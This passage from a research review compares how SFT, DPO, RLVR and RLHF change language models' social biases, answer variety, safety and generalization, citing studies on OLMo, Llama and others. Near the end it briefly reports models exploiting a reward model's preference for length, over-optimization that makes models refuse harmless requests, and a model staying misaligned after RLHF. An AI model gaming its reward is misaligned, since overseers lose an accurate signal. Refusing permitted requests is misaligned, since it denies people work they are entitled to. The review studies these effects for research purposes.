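The measure is zero if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they appear together twice as often. The researchers subtracted the figure for the contradicting word from the figure for the stereotypical one. The model tended to show a stronger stereotypical preference on pairs with a larger difference, even after the researchers adjusted for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation was absent before training, appeared by step 2,000 and persisted through SFT, DPO and RLVR. It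 is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody removed the associations from the data and retrained the model.

The table shows how often OLMo 2 1B favoured the stereotype on CrowS-Pairs.

| Type of bias (number of pairs) | Untrained | Before SFT | After SFT | After DPO | Final, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (1,677) | 46.1% | 59.8% | 59.1% | 59.9% | 59.7% |
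| Race or colour (508) | 52.6% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| Gender (320) | 56.9% | 62.2% | 64.7% | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Nationality (216) | 38.4% | 53.2% | 56.5% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Religion (111) | 20.7% | 43.2% | 41.4% | 43.2% | 44.1% |
| Sexual orientation (93) | 28.0% | 48.4% | 40.9% | 41.9% | 40.9% |
| Age (91) | 34.1% | 60.4% | 60.4% | 60.4% | 60.4% |

The overall score stayed within one point after pretraining, partly because changes in different types of bias cancelled out. SFT lowered the scores for race and sexual orientation and raised those for gender and nationality. DPO and RLVR changed these scores less. Some of the shifts come from very few sentence pairs. The 7.5-point drop for sexual orientation, for example, is a net change of seven pairs.

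The first column gives scores for an untrained model, which assigns every token about the same probability, so its scores depend mostly on how the sentences divide into tokens. The test still counts it as rejecting religious stereotypes almost 80% of the time. A score of 50% is therefore not a dependable sign of neutrality, and changes between checkpoints are more informative than distance from 50%.

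Even those changes are easy to get wrong, because the base version of OLMo 2 1B that the Allen Institute released is not the one it fine-tuned. Yahia and colleagues compared the weights and found almost no similarity between the released base model and the finished assistant, but a similarity of 0.995 (out of 1) between the assistant and the last checkpoint of a separate late-pretraining run. They used that checkpoint when they analyzed the model's internal activity, and the "Before SFT" column above uses it too.

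For comparison, Yahia and colleagues also tested ten copies of Pythia 410M that differed only in their random seed, and 25 models with one billion parameters that differed in their pretraining data. CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 3.9 points across the seeds and by 7.8 points across the pretraining datasets. The score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points between seeds, so a small change in one type of bias in a single training run may come only from the seed.

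The evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Ordinary SFT and DPO left these scores about where they were, but none of the recipes was designed to reduce stereotyping. Changing the pretraining data did not reliably reduce bias either. Removing Reddit posts brought the gender scores closer to 50% but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. One quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points on one collection of web text and lowered it by 1.9 points on another.

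### Moving internal activity between models

Two models can get the same score for different reasons. To see whether post-training had changed how the models produce their stereotypes, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching, which copies a piece of internal activity from one run of a model into another. They measured bias by the average gap in log probability between the two sentences in each of $N$ pairs:

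$$\text{LPD}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log P(x_i^{\text{stereo}})-\log P(x_i^{\text{anti}})\Big]$$

Here $\log P$ is an average per token. Unlike the percentage scores, this measure also reflects how strongly the model prefers one sentence.

One pair says that Italy is known for being full of lazy people, or of diligent people. The model first reads both sentences normally while the researchers record its activity at every word and layer. They then add random noise to the word "Italy", which makes it hard for the model to tell which country the sentence is about, and the preference usually shrinks. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore the recorded activity at one word and one layer. The share of the lost preference that comes back is

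$$\text{NIE}=\frac{\text{LPD}_{\text{restored}}-\text{LPD}_{\text{noisy}}}{\text{LPD}_{\text{normal}}-\text{LPD}_{\text{noisy}}}$$

In OLMo 2 1B before SFT, the gap for gender stereotypes was 0.241 in the normal run and 0.145 with noise. Restoring the activity at the noisy word after the first layer recovered 70% of the difference, compared with 69% in the finished assistant. The pattern across layers was also similar before and after post-training in OLMo 2 and in small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models.

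The researchers then put the base model's recorded activity into the assistant, and the assistant's into the base model. The transplanted activity worked almost as well as the model's own. After the first layer, the recovered share differed by at most 0.024 across three model families and three types of bias, which is within the margin of error. The assistant can evidently still use the base model's representations of these groups, so post-training did not replace them with incompatible ones.

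This is weaker evidence about bias than it may seem. Post-training changed these models' weights very little, so their activity might be interchangeable on almost any subject. A useful control would be to test a behaviour that post-training is known to change, such as refusing harmful requests. The noise also removed only about 40% of OLMo's preference for gender stereotypes. The rest must have come from something other than the noisy word, perhaps how common the remaining words are, and the experiment reveals little about it.

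Post-training changed the strength of preferences by a statistically significant amount in three of nine comparisons. All three changes were increases, of 8% for gender and 14% for professions in OLMo 2, and 10% for professions in Qwen2.5.

### Stories about workers

Post-training looks much more influential when models write freely. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) collected 19,200 short stories from four checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Each prompt named one of 15 occupations and specified whether the worker had gone to university. Half the stories came from prompts that gave the worker's gender, and half from prompts that let the model choose it.

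When the prompt left gender open, a separate language model labelled the worker in each story as a man, a woman or neither. On stories with a stated gender, 90.5% of its labels were right. The table compares the odds that the worker was a woman with the base model's odds, after adjusting for occupation, education and sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is). The last row converts the odds into percentages for a case where the base model would choose a woman half the time.

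| | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a woman, relative to base model | 2.31 | 2.77 | 3.14 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.72–3.11 | 1.65–4.65 | 2.14–4.62 |
| Share of women if the base share is 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |

Most of the increase in social bias had appeared by the end of SFT. The estimates rise at every stage, but their confidence intervals overlap heavily, so it is uncertain whether DPO and RLVR added to the bias.

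Whether this counts as more bias or less depends on the comparison. In nearly all of the 84 occupations from which Gadhia and colleagues chose their 15, the base model already wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce would suggest, and post-training widened that gap. The researchers use the workforce figures as a reference point and don't argue that a model should match them. The differences between occupations remained large at every stage, with secretaries and nurses usually women and carpenters and mechanics usually men.

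Training also changed how varied the stories with a stated gender were. To measure variety, the researchers converted each story into a list of numbers that represents its content and calculated the average distance between stories from the same prompt. Low variety can be a sign of stereotyping, because the model is telling much the same story about everyone in a group. In the base model, stories about women were more varied than those about men by 0.23 standard deviations. SFT increased variety by 0.99 standard deviations for men but only 0.27 for women. After RLVR, the increase over the base model was 0.84 for men and 0.13 for women, and the increase for women was not statistically significant. This reversed the original difference, leaving stories about women about half a standard deviation less varied than those about men.

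This reversal did not occur when the model supplied the gender itself. Stating that the worker is a woman seems to narrow what the tuned models write.

Stories about both genders became less positive in tone after post-training, and the drop was larger for stories about men. The prompt asks for the worker's challenges, so tuned models may simply be better at including them. Gender affected tone less than class did. In the base model, women received higher regard than men by 0.20 standard deviations. Across all checkpoints, a university education raised regard by 0.54, and teachers scored 2.15 above mechanics.

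### What the training data can explain

Gadhia and colleagues searched OLMo 3's SFT data, which has about 2.1 million examples, for the source of the extra women. Female words such as "she" and "mother" appeared 7.7% more often than male ones, a difference much too small to explain odds that more than doubled. Mentions of the 15 occupations don't explain the increase either, since most of these leaned male.

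However, the search was not thorough enough to rule out the SFT data. The check on occupations covered only the users' side of each conversation, whereas SFT normally trains the model on the answers. Counting words across all the examples could also miss a strong pattern in a small part of them. If the fictional workers in the example answers were mostly women, the model could learn that pattern even though the dataset was nearly balanced overall.

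*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the first OLMo 7B, searched the model's pretraining data for 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in the same sentences. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The researchers then had the base model, the SFT model and a version with SFT and DPO write more than three million texts about these occupations.

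Each occupation's score measures how far its split between men and women was from even. An even split scores 0, an 80–20 split scores 0.3, and an occupation with only one gender scores 0.5.

| Sector | Pretraining data | Base model | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
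| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Life and social science | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The base model exaggerated the imbalance in its data, turning a 75–25 split into 85–15 on average. SFT lowered the average bias score and DPO raised it again to 0.25, but the score doesn't show the direction of the bias. In engineering, the base model's 0.38 reflects a large majority of men, while the 0.20 after DPO reflects a majority of women. DPO mostly pushed the model further in the opposite direction from the base model's bias, which a developer who saw only the average might mistake for a return of the old bias.

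In UltraFeedback, the dataset used for DPO, the preferred answers leaned male by 12.8% and the rejected answers by 20.4%. DPO trains on the contrast between the two, so it can push a model towards female words even when both kinds of answer use more male ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this contributed to the increase in women, but they didn't retrain the model on balanced pairs to check.

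### Choosing between job applicants

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested a decision with clearer consequences by asking models which of two applicants to interview for a job vacancy. They changed one applicant's name to suggest a different race or gender, or the graduation year to suggest an age under 35 or over 45, and left the rest of the profile unchanged. They showed every pair in both orders and collected 121,600 decisions from each model.

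The table follows the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through training and shows how much each trait changed an applicant's chance of an interview, in percentage points.

| Applicant's trait | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, compared with younger | −5.1 | −10.1 | −9.4 | −9.3 |
| Black, compared with white | +2.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Woman, compared with man | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.3 | +2.4 |

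The penalty for older applicants doubled at SFT and hardly changed afterwards. SFT also removed a small preference for Black applicants and had no effect on the preference for women.

Only OLMo has checkpoints for every stage, but Bone and colleagues also compared the base and released versions of nine other models. Across the ten models, post-training lowered an older applicant's chances by a further 3.6 points, and the shift was negative in eight of them. The average shifts for race and gender were smaller and came largely from one or two models. Post-training also increased the age penalty when the models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, but only by 0.075 points.

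SFT also made OLMo give more weight to how well an applicant's skills matched the job, so the age penalty may have grown only because the model became more sensitive to the profiles' details in general. This explanation is plausible for IBM's Granite 4, whose base version gave almost no weight to either skills or age. It can't fully explain the result for OLMo, because greater sensitivity should have strengthened the effects of race and gender too.

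The profiles themselves may have contributed. The researchers chose job titles and skills without regard to age, so a 1991 graduate could have the same title as a 2015 graduate. A model might take the older graduate's title as a sign of a stalled career, but older applicants would still be at a disadvantage.

The bias matters more because the models tend to agree. Bone and colleagues counted the applicants who had less than a 50% chance with at least nine of the ten models. Post-training raised the share of such applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%, mostly because the models had come to agree about qualifications. But the share was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones, a difference that qualifications can't explain because both groups had the same ones.

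### Why the answers differ

On CrowS-Pairs, OLMo 2 1B's age score was 60.4% before SFT and after every later stage. In the hiring test, the age penalty of a larger and newer OLMo model doubled. A score based on sentence pairs can easily miss such a change, because it counts only which sentence is more probable. A model's preference for a stereotype could strengthen from 51–49 to 90–10 without changing the score. The test also uses benchmark sentences rather than replies to a user, while SFT mainly trains a model to reply.

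The results on gender are easier to reconcile, because Yahia and colleagues tested for stereotypes about who does which job, while the odds that Gadhia and colleagues report are about the overall number of women. Suppose a base model's odds of making the worker in a story a woman are 8 to 1 for a secretary and 1 to 100 for a carpenter. If post-training triples both, they become 24 to 1 and 3 to 100. The stories now contain more women, but the odds for a secretary are still 800 times those for a carpenter, so the stereotype is as strong as before.

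However, the regression behind those odds assumes that each training stage has the same effect on every occupation, so it can't show whether a stage weakened the stereotype. Thaler and colleagues' data suggest that the effect varied by occupation. The share of texts about women was 51 percentage points higher after DPO than in the pretraining data for architecture and engineering, but only 10 points higher for construction.

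Differences in the prompts also make it hard to tell how much SFT affected bias. Gadhia and colleagues had the base model continue a description that ended with the opening of a story, such as "The carpenter is", but told the tuned models to write a story. The jump in the number of women between the base model and the SFT model could therefore come partly from the new prompt. The SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints received the same prompts, but the differences between them are small and uncertain. Thaler and colleagues had the same problem, since they gave the base model unfinished sentences and the tuned models questions. Running the tuned models on the base model's prompts would help separate the effect of training from that of the prompt.

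Using one prompt for every checkpoint may make some models look fairer than they are. Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social groups. The two smaller OLMo 2 models strongly favoured particular answer letters, even after post-training, and their bias scores were close to zero. Those scores don't show that the models are fair, because a model that favours a letter or position, as DaVinci did with the last option, can score near zero even if it is biased. Some base models in the hiring test may have looked fair for a similar reason.

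The studies also used different generations of OLMo, with 1 to 32 billion parameters and different SFT data. Nobody has run all these tests on the same checkpoints. The content of the SFT data probably matters a good deal, as the earlier results on gender-diverse people suggest, although the base model seemed to matter more for cognitive biases.

To find the stage that caused a bias, a developer therefore needs to test each checkpoint on the task the finished model will do. For a hiring tool, the developer would give every checkpoint the same job applications, because a stable stereotype score would not have revealed the larger penalty for age.

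## What changes when reinforcement learning is added

A series of checkpoints can show when a problem appears, but not whether RLHF would have prevented it. To test that, researchers must train copies of the same model with different methods and compare them. The results are hard to interpret because RLHF adds both a separate reward model and answers the model generates during training, and either could explain a difference from DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs.

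### PPO against DPO

Xu and colleagues, who proved that DPO can reach bad solutions that RLHF can't, also compared the two methods on real tasks in 2024. They trained Llama 2 7B on the HH conversations with DPO and with PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answers in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

They also tried iterative DPO, in which the model writes new answers, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. PPO's lead over this version was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

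The differences were larger on a safety dataset, where the preferred answer was the safer one unless both were safe. Helpfulness in the table is a reward model's score relative to a public model trained on the same kind of data.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after more SFT, on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
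| Same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the first SFT model | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Unlike PPO, DPO did badly when the starting model had been trained on quite different data. Choosing the preference pairs carefully recovered most of the safety, which fits the experiments by Razin and colleagues, in which training on pairs of two refusals made models refuse less. Iterative DPO, which adds fresh answers and a reward model, recovered all of the safety but little of the helpfulness, so it still did not match PPO here.

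The most extreme result came from competitive programming. After DPO on a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved none of the test problems and often wrote meaningless code fragments. The same model solved 15.2% of them after SFT, 3.2% after iterative DPO and 22.4% after PPO. The PPO reward came from running the programs on test cases, so this was RLVR, and the result is weak evidence of how well a learned reward model would have done.

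PPO also needed a lot of tuning. On the introductory problems of APPS, another programming benchmark, the SFT model solved 38.6% and the first PPO version 18.0%. Three changes raised PPO's score to 44.4%: putting the training signal on a common scale, using much larger batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the trained one. With a 7-billion-parameter model, even the tuned version scored slightly below SFT. A developer who adds reinforcement learning with ordinary settings may end up with a worse model.

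### Better answers, less variety

The card-game experiments of Chu and colleagues compared SFT with RLVR but did not test how SFT compares with RLHF on open-ended requests. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, using first-generation LLaMA 7B. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. For instruction following, they tested existing SFT and RLHF models on two unfamiliar sets of prompts. The harder set had requests with several steps that build on one another.

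They also included best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. This uses the reward model without reinforcement learning, so it helps to show whether a gain comes from the reward model or from reinforcement learning.

GPT-4 judged RLHF's outputs better than SFT's on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In summarization, best-of-16 did even better than RLHF, and all three methods lost about the same amount of quality when they moved from Reddit posts to news articles. In instruction following, RLHF beat best-of-16. It also lost much less quality than SFT on the harder unfamiliar set, but the methods' losses were about equal on the easier one.

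RLHF seems to generalize better than SFT when requests differ a lot from the training data. The evidence is limited because the reward model for summaries was trained on about 64,000 human comparisons that SFT never used, and some of RLHF's advantage may come from that extra information. SFT on many varied answers per prompt, which worked well for Hou and colleagues, might also have narrowed the gap.

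The drawback was less varied output. Kirk and colleagues had each summarization model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and content than the SFT model's, though the models did not differ meaningfully on a measure of whether the summaries contradicted one another. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike after RLHF. Best-of-16 did not have this second effect, so the reward model alone can't explain it.

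In the experiment, a stronger KL penalty lowered both the quality and the variety of the summaries. In theory, it should have restored some of the SFT model's variety, and nobody has fully explained the result.

RLHF reduces the variety of a model's answers more than SFT does, but not clearly more than DPO does. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) found that answers to the same prompt became more alike in content after both PPO and DPO, and that their combined measure of variety differed little between methods. Slocum and colleagues predict a similar loss of variety from RLHF and DPO, because both have the same optimum, which exaggerates whatever most raters prefer.

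### Separating fresh answers from the reward model

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For chat, the model answered real user requests, a reward model scored the answers, and DPO trained on the best and worst answer to each request. The DPO versions differed only in how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the answers. Ordinary DPO never updated it, so all its pairs came from the starting model, while online DPO updated it after every training step.

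They also trained a model with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm best known from RLVR. GRPO is a form of RLHF when it uses a learned reward model, as it did here. For mathematics, they repeated the comparison with an automatic checker in place of the reward model. The first two columns of the table show scores from AI judges on chat benchmarks. The third shows the accuracy of the separately trained maths models on a standard maths test.

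| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7% |
| DPO, new answers every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1% |

DPO on fixed pairs scored lower, which its lack of newly generated answers can explain. The reward model can't be the cause, because DPO on fixed pairs used the same one for its labels. When DPO and GRPO both trained on new answers, neither was consistently better. Generating new answers every 10 steps was enough to get most of the gain, although on chat requests, waiting 100 steps made training unstable.

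The experiment covers a single starting model, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Humanline* (2025) cites earlier results in which PPO performed about as well as DPO when both used a fixed dataset, so PPO loses its advantage without fresh answers. It also reports that online DPO closes much, but not all, of the gap with PPO. The iterative DPO that Xu and colleagues tested may have trailed PPO partly because it collected new answers only between rounds of training.

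*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that any method that learns only from the base model's answers can need exponentially more data than DPO with fresh answers generated during training. The intuition is that a weak model rarely writes excellent answers, so pairs of its answers provide little information about how to choose between excellent ones. As the model improves, its new pairs compare better answers.

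Fresh answers also help with likelihood displacement. Lanchantin and colleagues added an SFT loss on the preferred answers, a common remedy for displacement, but it did not improve the maths models. They explain that the preferred answers had not lost much probability without it.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) includes a small experiment comparing DPO and GRPO on a task that requires replies in a strict format. At low β, the model trained with DPO on fixed pairs often broke the format. The model trained with GRPO kept it every time, even with β at zero, because training penalized any badly formed answer as soon as the model wrote it. The task is very narrow, though, and a rule that detects a broken format is far more reliable than a reward model.

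In ordinary chat, people can't label thousands of new answers while a model trains, and no program can check whether a summary is good. A developer who wants to train on new answers to open-ended requests therefore has to use a reward model or an AI judge, which brings back the scorer's biases.

### When fixed pairs were enough

Fixed pairs can still work well if they show the right contrast. Janiak and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on general instructions, then applied several methods to a mixture of general and safety preferences. In the safety pairs they selected for training, one answer was safe and the other was not. The table shows how often each model answered harmful requests it should have refused, on the familiar dataset and two unfamiliar ones. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad.

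| Method | Familiar | Unfamiliar, first set | Unfamiliar, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best-of-16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |

DPO did better than PPO on two of the three datasets and nearly as well on the other. This contrasts with the safety results of Xu and colleagues, whose unfiltered data included many pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe. The SFT model is a poor baseline because, unlike the others, it had seen no safety data. ORPO, KTO and DPO are easier to compare because none used a reward model or newly generated answers, yet their results varied widely. "Without RLHF" is evidently too broad a category to predict how safe a model will be.

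Best-of-16 used the same reward model as PPO but barely improved on SFT. If all 16 answers comply with a harmful request, picking the best one doesn't help, whereas PPO can make refusals common. In Kirk and colleagues' summarization task, the SFT model already wrote some good summaries, so picking among them was enough.

The AI judge also rated DPO's answers as less concise than the SFT model's, and PPO's as more concise than the SFT model's. This is weaker evidence, because the judge agreed with people only 63% of the time on conciseness, compared with 98% on safety. An earlier PPO model, trained on the same general data but without the safety pairs, tended to write long answers. So RLHF doesn't prevent length bias, and the amount of bias depends on what else the preferences reward.

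### What ordinary preferences do to social bias

Neither PPO nor DPO removes a social bias that the preference data barely address. *More RLHF, More Trust?* applied each method separately to the same SFT models, using the HH conversations. Agreement with stereotypes rose, mostly because of SFT. The paper also measured four other traits.

PPO and DPO had similar effects. The models failed to recognize 56.8% of morally wrong actions before any of this training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. Accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by about a quarter on average, again mostly because of SFT. The models also became more likely to reveal private information that a user had asked them to protect, mostly because of PPO or DPO. Toxicity hardly changed. The models are now old and had at most 7 billion parameters, but the comparison is useful because PPO and DPO started from the same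 point and used the same source of preferences.

The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes a similar result from earlier work. RLHF models expressed more positive sentiment towards every group, but the differences between groups resembled those in the underlying model, so improving sentiment overall can leave bias in place.

### Training a model to be less biased

Developers can instead write preference pairs to reduce bias. For *BiasDPO*, Allam (2024) made a dataset of more than 1,100 prompts about gender, race and religion, each with a biased and a less biased answer. One prompt is to fill in the missing pronoun in a sentence about a nurse. The rejected answer is "she", and the preferred one explains that the pronoun can't be determined. Allam trained Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on these pairs with several loss functions. IPO with β at 0.01 worked best, raising accuracy on the BBQ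 questions about social groups from 50% to 65%.

That gain may be overstated, because Allam used BBQ to choose the loss and β, and because the training pairs directly prepare a model for one type of BBQ question, where the context doesn't settle the answer. Results on freely written text were mixed. Toxicity fell from 0.17 to 0.11 on one benchmark. On another, it fell slightly overall but rose for texts about race, from 0.0144 to 0.0164, and for texts about religion, from 0.047 to 0.061. Allam made no comparison with SFT or PPO.

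In *Do the Right Thing, Just Debias!*, Roy, Khanna and colleagues (2024) compared the three by training Flan-T5 to rewrite biased sentences neutrally. They used the older WIKIBIAS dataset and ANUBIS, a set of 1,507 sentence pairs that GPT-4 wrote and people checked. For PPO, the reward came from a classifier that labeled sentences as biased or unbiased. The scores below are BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a rewrite shares with the reference rewrite.

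| Training data | Test data | SFT | SFT, then PPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANUBIS | WIKIBIAS | 60.7 | 69.5 | 42.8 |
| WIKIBIAS | ANUBIS | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| ANUBIS | ANUBIS | 3.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| WIKIBIAS | WIKIBIAS | 53.8 | 49.8 | 53.5 |

Roy and colleagues conclude that PPO generalizes better than SFT and that DPO is comparable to SFT. The claim about PPO depends on a single row of results, since PPO made no real difference to transfer in the other direction. DPO is comparable to SFT in three rows but much worse in the transfer from ANUBIS to WIKIBIAS.

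Even the PPO result may have little to do with bias. SFT on ANUBIS scored higher on the WIKIBIAS test than SFT on WIKIBIAS itself, which is odd if the score reflects how well a model has learned the task. Roy and colleagues point out that some WIKIBIAS rewrites change only a word or two and leave the bias in place. A model that hardly altered a sentence could therefore get a high BLEU score. Testing whether the rewritten sentences were less biased would be more informative.

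### Pushing past neutral

Training against a bias can also overcorrect it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, trained Llama 3 8B on StereoSet, where a score above 50% means the model favours stereotypical sentences. With DPO, the score kept falling as training continued, eventually dropping below 50%, where the model favoured sentences that contradict stereotypes. With SFT, the score rarely fell below 50%.

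This doesn't show that SFT is safer, because Liu and colleagues trained the two methods toward different goals. The SFT data had equal numbers of stereotypical and contradicting sentences, which encourages balance, while the DPO labels always marked the contradicting sentence as preferred. DPO learned that preference, and nothing in its loss rewards neutrality.

IPO stops at a fixed distance from the reference model, which may not be where the model is neutral. Suppose training triples the odds in favour of the sentence that contradicts a stereotype. A bias of 3 to 1 towards the stereotype disappears, but a bias of 1.2 to 1 becomes 2.5 to 1 in the other direction. Models have stronger biases about some groups than others, so no single setting makes a model neutral about all of them.

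Switching to RLHF would not solve this because RLHF has the same optimum as DPO. In the earlier example of stories about surgeons, a preference held by 60% of raters was enough to reverse the bias at β = 0.1. The KL penalty only limits how far the model moves, and a suitable distance for one bias is too far for another.

Liu and colleagues handle the problem by checking scores during training. Their method, BiasUnlearn, lowers the probability of stereotypical sentences and trains on sentences that contradict the stereotypes. If the score for one type of bias falls below 50%, the method swaps the two sets for that type. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 67.7% to 51.7%, with almost no change in its ability to tell sensible sentences from senseless ones. The method needs a separate test set for each type of bias, and a score of 50% does not reliably indicate neutrality.

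They also copied the weight changes learned on the base model into Llama 3's instruction-tuned version. Its score fell from 66.0% to 50.8% without further training. This supports Yahia and colleagues' finding that tuned models still use much the same internal representations of social groups as their base models.

### Problems that a learned reward brings

Training against a reward model rewards the language model for exploiting the reward model's mistakes. In the chat experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, answers generally grew longer during training on newly generated answers, because the reward model favoured length. The researchers limited this effect by choosing checkpoints using length-adjusted scores. A model trained on fixed pairs cannot exploit unnoticed flaws in the reward model this way.

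The same training made the model much worse at mathematics. After online DPO on chat requests alone, accuracy on the maths test fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. A model that had first reached 58.7% through maths training fell to 33.3% after chat training. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers limits forgetting, but they rewarded correct results. Training with a reward model that gives high scores to pleasant, thorough chat evidently does not limit forgetting in the same way. Training on chat and maths requests together largely solved the problem. The model scored 57.3% on the maths test, and its chat scores were slightly higher than after chat training alone.

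Too much optimization can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Janiak and colleagues tuned PPO's KL penalty to keep the divergence below 6, because false refusals rose steeply beyond that point. This is over-optimization in the usual sense, since refusing more often presumably still earned higher scores from a reward model that had learned to favor safe responses.

RLHF has some theoretical support. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove an upper bound on the gap between an RLHF-trained model's performance on training data and on new data. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training examples, so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features of possible answers. The second assumption doesn't hold for answers unlike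 those a reward model learned from, which is where reward models tend to fail. The result also doesn't compare RLHF with DPO.

### Which problems RLHF reduces, shares or worsens

The table compares RLHF with methods that leave it out. An entry of "Reduced" does not always mean a developer needs RLHF, since online DPO often brings the same benefit.

| Problem | Effect of RLHF | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
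| Probability shifts to answers nobody rated | Reduced | The KL penalty applies to new answers, and training can lower the probability of bad ones |
| Preference pairs unlike the model's own answers | Reduced | PPO reached 99.5% safe answers where DPO reached 55.4% (Xu and colleagues) |
| Poor answers to unfamiliar requests after SFT | Reduced on some tasks | Clear gain on multi-step instructions, none specific to unfamiliar texts in summarization (Kirk and colleagues) |
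| Over-optimization | Shared, often milder | Quality rises and then falls with both, but falls further on fixed data |
| Majority taste drowns out minority taste | Shared | RLHF and DPO have the same optimum |
| Stereotypes from pretraining or SFT | Shared | Similar rise in agreement with PPO and DPO (*More RLHF, More Trust?*) |
| Covert dialect bias | Shared | It persisted after RLOO, though in a small test |
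| Less varied answers | Worse than SFT, similar to DPO | Summaries of one post became more alike (Kirk and colleagues) |
| Exploiting flaws in the scorer | Worse than with fixed pairs | Longer answers under a reward model that favours length (Lanchantin and colleagues) |

The evidence for the reductions is strongest where a program or a clear rule supplied the reward, and weakest for open-ended requests, where a developer would need RLHF. The table omits cognitive biases and the spill-over from narrow training data because none of these head-to-head comparisons tested them. There is little reason to expect RLHF to reliably remove either. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 showed a stronger certainty effect than its predecessor, which was trained without RLHF, and a model in the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues stayed misaligned in some contexts after RLHF.
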